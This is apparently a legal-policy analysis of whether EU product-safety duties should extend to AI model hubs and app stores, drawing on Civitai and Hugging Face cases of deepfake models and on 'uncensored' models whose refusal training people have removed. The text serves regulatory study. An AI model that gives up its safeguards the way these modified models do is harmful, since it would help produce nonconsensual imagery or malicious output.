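Under the AI Act, distributors of high-risk systems must verify before supplying a system that it carries the CE marking and comes with a declaration of conformity and instructions. They must hold it back if they have reason to believe it does not comply. These duties are among those postponed to 2027 and 2028. An app store that only hosts other companies' apps may not be a distributor, if the MDCG's reasoning also applies to the AI Act. A hub that stores only a model's parameters is even less likely to be one, because the duties concern complete AI systems.

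Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned certain "nudification" systems, which generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if it places such a system on the market for that purpose, or if the system lacks adequate safeguards and the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes. The ban in European Union Regulation 2026/1744 applies to providers and to deployers, who use the systems. Neither its text nor the recitals explaining it require hosts or app stores to look for banned systems. A store or hub could still lose the DSA's hosting exemption if it ignored a notice that clearly identified a banned system.

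The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to a specific rule for hubs. Under one of its recitals, merely hosting software on an open repository does not count as making it available on the market, and the host becomes a distributor only if it supplies the software itself in the course of a commercial activity. A model hub could rely on this recital if the files it hosts count as software.

The Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers compensation for defective products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A platform can be liable for a defective product if consumers would think the platform was the supplier, the same test that the DSA uses for consumer protection claims. Even then, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, an online marketplace is liable only if it fails to identify an EU-based manufacturer, importer or fulfilment service provider, or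 its own distributor, within one month of the claimant's request. The directive's platform clause applies where consumers can make distance contracts with traders and does not require a "sale of products", so it could cover an app store even if a court ruled that a chatbot subscription was not a sale.

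## The arguments for and against extending the duties to AI intermediaries

### Who has argued for rules on model hubs

*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) argues that model hubs fall into a gap between the DSA and the AI Act. The DSA's most demanding rules apply only to very large platforms, and hubs tend to miss the threshold because they reach the public indirectly, through a much smaller number of developers. The AI Act places duties on those who build or use AI. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides these duties among model providers, fine-tuners, integrators (who build models into products) and deployers. A site that only hosts other people's models fits none of these categories.

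Hubs might count as "distributors" under the AI Act, but Gorwa and Veale warn that stretching the term to cover online marketplaces would create the conflict with the hosting exemption that the GPSR avoids. They suggest that legislators could write rules specifically for hubs, with standards for complaints handling, due process and transparency. Using Article 22 as the template for such rules is an inference from the two bodies of law, not something Gorwa and Veale propose.

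### What hubs have done on their own

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher, trained an open language model on posts from a 4chan board known for hateful content. He let the chatbot post there more than 30,000 times and uploaded the model, GPT-4chan, to Hugging Face. Gorwa and Veale recount that Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. Three days later its chief executive offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let visitors try it in a browser. Staff eventually blocked all access to the model.

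Civitai began in late 2022 with almost no moderation, and its staff had copied its terms of service from a standard text. By mid-2023 it prohibited sexual or suggestive depictions of real people, but it relied on uploaders to say whether a model represented a real person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity" at the end of 2024, with almost 15 million downloads in total. In a separate sample from Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% of the models of identifiable people depicted women. The study relied on names, tags and descriptions and generated no images, so it doesn't show what users made with the models. It also found that Civitai's rules covered the sample images on a model's page more clearly than the model itself.

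Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, citing new legislation and pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. It then deleted at least 50,000 of them. Users had organised to save copies, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, under names such as "Test model". Hugging Face's policy in July 2025 banned sexual content made without consent, but 404 Media found no explicit ban on models of real people.

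Developers usually train language models to refuse harmful requests, but other people remove that training and publish the "uncensored" result. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, found 3,471 such models on Hugging Face and another 8,164 repackaged copies, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers. An AI model classified the pages and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the counts are approximate. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used a different method and found 11,598, of which Hugging Face had flagged about 17% as unsuitable for some audiences. Uncensored models are not necessarily illegal or dangerous. Security researchers, for example, may want a model that will discuss malware.

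### The case for extending the duties

Authorities can reach a hub far more easily than its uploaders. The "Celebrity" models on Civitai came from 2,804 accounts, about half of which had uploaded only one. Many uploaders use pseudonyms, and some live outside the EU. But a single company controlled the site and could delete the files.

Civitai's ban shows how much a hub can do under pressure. Much of that pressure came from payment companies, which do not have to give uploaders reasons or hear an appeal. Under a rule like Article 22, the pressure would come from a public authority whose decisions a court can review.

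Nor would hubs have to test everything they host, because they would act mainly on orders and notices.

Removing a model from hosting sites has some value even when copies survive elsewhere. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the release of a model's parameters is irreversible, but removal is still a significant barrier to many casual malicious users.

### When is a model dangerous?

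Article 22 depends on an authority being able to establish that a product is dangerous. An authority can test a high chair by pulling on the latch, but no agreed test exists for a model, partly because, as Gorwa and Veale explain, a model is both content and a tool. A model can memorise parts of its training data, so one that readily reproduces an illegal image is much like a compressed copy of that image. But the same model can perform tasks that its developer never planned.

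A hub could judge a model by its intended use, its actual misuse or its potential misuse, and the results would differ. A model trained on photographs of one actress and tagged "porn" fails on intended use alone. A general image model passes that test, yet Hawkins and colleagues report that users can adapt one to depict a particular person with as few as 20 photographs, a consumer-grade computer and about 15 minutes. If potential misuse is enough for a model to count as dangerous, the general model does too, as do most capable image models.

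The GPSR defines safety in terms of "normal or reasonably foreseeable" use. This test works for a chair, which has few uses, but almost any use of a general model is foreseeable. The regulation also protects the health and safety of consumers, but the women in these images are usually not the model's users, so a rule for hubs would probably have to protect third parties explicitly.

The AI Act's ban on nudification systems does this for one kind of harm, with a test based on foreseeable and reproducible output. Such a test would be harder to write for uncensored language models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that used them and classed a quarter as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

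### The duties one by one

#### Registration and authority access

The registration duty is easy to extend to AI intermediaries, since a hub or app store can name a contact for authorities as readily as a shopping site can. It fails only where no company runs the service. Gorwa and Veale describe one example, Shoggoth, a peer-to-peer hub that its creators built to resist moderation.

The duty to give authorities access to data may work better for AI models than for physical goods. Hugging Face already publishes each model's author, creation date, download count and tags in machine-readable form, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). However, a name like "Test model" doesn't show what the model does, so an authority may have to run it to find out. An office that normally checks toys and furniture may lack the staff and computing power to do that.

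#### Orders

A hub can remove one model's page as easily as a marketplace can remove one listing. Part of the legal power to require this already exists, because the Market Surveillance Regulation lets authorities under the AI Act order takedowns, as Gorwa and Veale note. A rule modelled on Article 22 would add a registered contact and a two-day deadline for complying with these orders.

Hubs can also act without removing a model, by adding a warning, requiring users to log in or restricting downloads to approved accounts. A hub that runs a demonstration of the model on its own servers can switch the demonstration off for everyone. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) notes that it is unclear who is responsible for such demonstrations under the AI Act, since Hugging Face supplies the interface but does not control the model. An order to an app store would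 stop new installations, but people could still use the system through a browser.

#### Notices

Three working days is enough for a hub to process a notice that identifies a known file or a page advertising sexual images of a named person. That deadline is much less realistic for a complaint that a model occasionally gives dangerous medical advice, because the hub could confirm it only by running many tests.

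Gorwa and Veale doubt that a notice normally gives a host knowledge of illegal content if verifying the complaint would take scientific analysis. They propose standard "evidence packs" that would tell complainants what test results or records of misuse to supply. These would help hubs decide on time but create more work for complainants. A person who discovers a sexual deepfake model of herself should not need test results to report it.

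#### Uploaders' details and documentation

App stores already collect contact details from traders. Large developers should also have little trouble documenting their models, because the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare several documents. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) lists these as technical documentation, information for developers who build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A hub could provide a field for each, as marketplaces do for the manufacturer's address.

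The duties would be hardest to apply to hobbyists. Someone who compresses another person's model cannot describe its training data, and a pseudonymous uploader may have good reasons not to publish an address. A hub could keep verified details private, but checking every uploader's identity would be expensive and would discourage some lawful sharing. Hawkins and colleagues suggest a narrower check, requiring anyone who uploads a model of a real person to provide evidence of that person's consent. This would go beyond Article 22, under which a trader's own promise of compliance is enough.

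#### Suspension

Suspending repeat offenders could have a large effect, because a few accounts do much of the uploading. One user had uploaded 975 of Civitai's "Celebrity" models, and three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged uncensored models that 10a Labs found. But one of those three had published more than 26,000 models, and the uncensored ones were incidental to its work, so suspending it would mainly remove lawful models. A suspended user can also open a new account unless the hub verifies identities.

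#### Recalls

App stores have customer records, as marketplaces do, and can also distribute a corrected version. The duty therefore suits them well.

The recall duty suits AI model hubs badly. A hub cannot withdraw copies that users have already downloaded, and if it allows downloads without an account, it does not know whom to notify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. There is also nothing to refund when the download was free. The hub can therefore only issue a public warning and, where it has contact details, warn users directly.

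#### Accident reports

A marketplace often hears about an accident because the buyer complains to it. Someone harmed by a chatbot may not know which model it uses, let alone where the developer downloaded that model. Hubs could report the incidents they learn of, but these would be a small and unrepresentative share. App stores are better placed to learn of incidents because users can complain about a named app.

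### An order against a model with 40 copies

Suppose someone fine-tunes a small language model to act as a diet coach, and its replies encourage teenagers to eat dangerously little. An authority tests the model, finds it dangerous and orders the hub hosting it to remove it and all identical copies. The hub holds 40 other versions on other accounts. Twelve are byte-identical, 15 are compressed, eight are models that other users have trained further, and five are merges with other models.

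The hub can find the 12 identical copies by comparing hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, whatever their names. The people who re-uploaded Civitai's models ran a website that used this method to direct visitors to the disguised copies, and 404 Media used the same site to find them. A hub can therefore search for exact copies more reliably than a marketplace that has to compare photographs and product names.

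The other 28 have different hashes, because changing even one number in a file normally changes its hash. The compressed versions probably behave much like the original, but they are not identical to it. Hugging Face lets uploaders tag their model with the one it was made from, and *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses these tags to trace derivatives. If ten of the 15 compressed versions carry the tag, an order that also covered tagged compressed versions would bring the total to 22 of 40, but uploaders who wanted to avoid removal would soon stop using the tag.

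The eight retrained models and five merges need individual testing because further training may have removed the dangerous behaviour or made it worse, and merging may have diluted it. Automatically removing all 13 would delete some safe models, while keeping them all up would probably leave some dangerous ones available. Under Article 22's logic, the authority should do this testing and issue further orders. The existing order does not affect copies that users have already downloaded.

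10a Labs found an average of 2.4 repackaged copies of each uncensored model and concluded that removing the original does little to reduce availability.

### Objections and replies

Hubs are often small, and many of their users share their work for free. Civitai had fewer than ten reported employees when Gorwa and Veale studied it, and Article 22's exemption for small firms would not cover duties concerning orders or notices. Registration and hash matching cost little, however. Handling complaints that require testing and checking uploaders' identities cost more, so legislators could leave the testing to authorities and limit identity checks to commercial or high-risk uploads. Teichmann notes that the AI Act relaxes some duties for developers who release a model openly, because they give up control over its use. Duties on hubs are consistent with this principle if they cover only what the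 hub still controls, such as the page, the stored file and the account.

Over-removal is a more serious concern. In 2020 the software-sharing site GitHub removed youtube-dl, a tool for downloading videos, after a copyright complaint from the music industry. It later restored the tool on legal advice and set up a $1 million fund to help developers contest such complaints. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping, because the underlying software's licence banned political use, it said. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* found that similar models of President Joe Biden stayed online.

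Reasoned orders from a public authority should produce fewer mistakes of this kind than private complaints and improvised policies. But Article 22 also sets a deadline for handling private notices, and a hub that fears losing its exemption has more reason to delete a doubtful model than to defend it. Uploaders would need a quick way to appeal, and the hub should publish a record of its removals, as GitHub does with the takedown requests it receives.

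Stricter rules could also drive models to less careful hosts. When Meta limited its first LLaMA model to researchers, users soon shared it through BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer network that no single company controls. The Civitai case is less discouraging. The 5,000 models that 404 Media found on Hugging Face amount to about a tenth of those Civitai deleted, although users were still uploading more and some copies may have gone elsewhere. Hugging Face is also a large, well-known company that the same rule could have covered. This supports giving all hubs common duties instead of relying on each site's policy.

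Convenience also matters, so pushing a model onto an obscure network would probably reduce its use. But according to 10a Labs, 43% of the applications built on uncensored models mention Ollama, a service that installs models with a single command, while 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. A rule that covered Hugging Face but missed Ollama would therefore leave the more popular route open.

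### China's rules for app stores

China makes app stores check AI apps before listing them. Its 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated text, images, audio and video, require stores to review these apps and verify that developers have completed the necessary security assessments and filings with the state. Stores must refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. Since September 2025, labelling rules have also required stores to ask developers whether their apps generate content with AI and, if so, to check their documents on how they label it.

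Article 22 has no equivalent to the check that China requires of app stores. The Chinese duties mainly concern paperwork, so a store that already reviews every app can manage them, and a similar check in the EU could catch a developer who gives false contact details. But checking paperwork gives the store little information about how a chatbot will behave after approval. The Chinese duties also rely on a state filing system and apply to the distribution of apps. A hub that receives a compressed model from a hobbyist would usually have no filing to verify.
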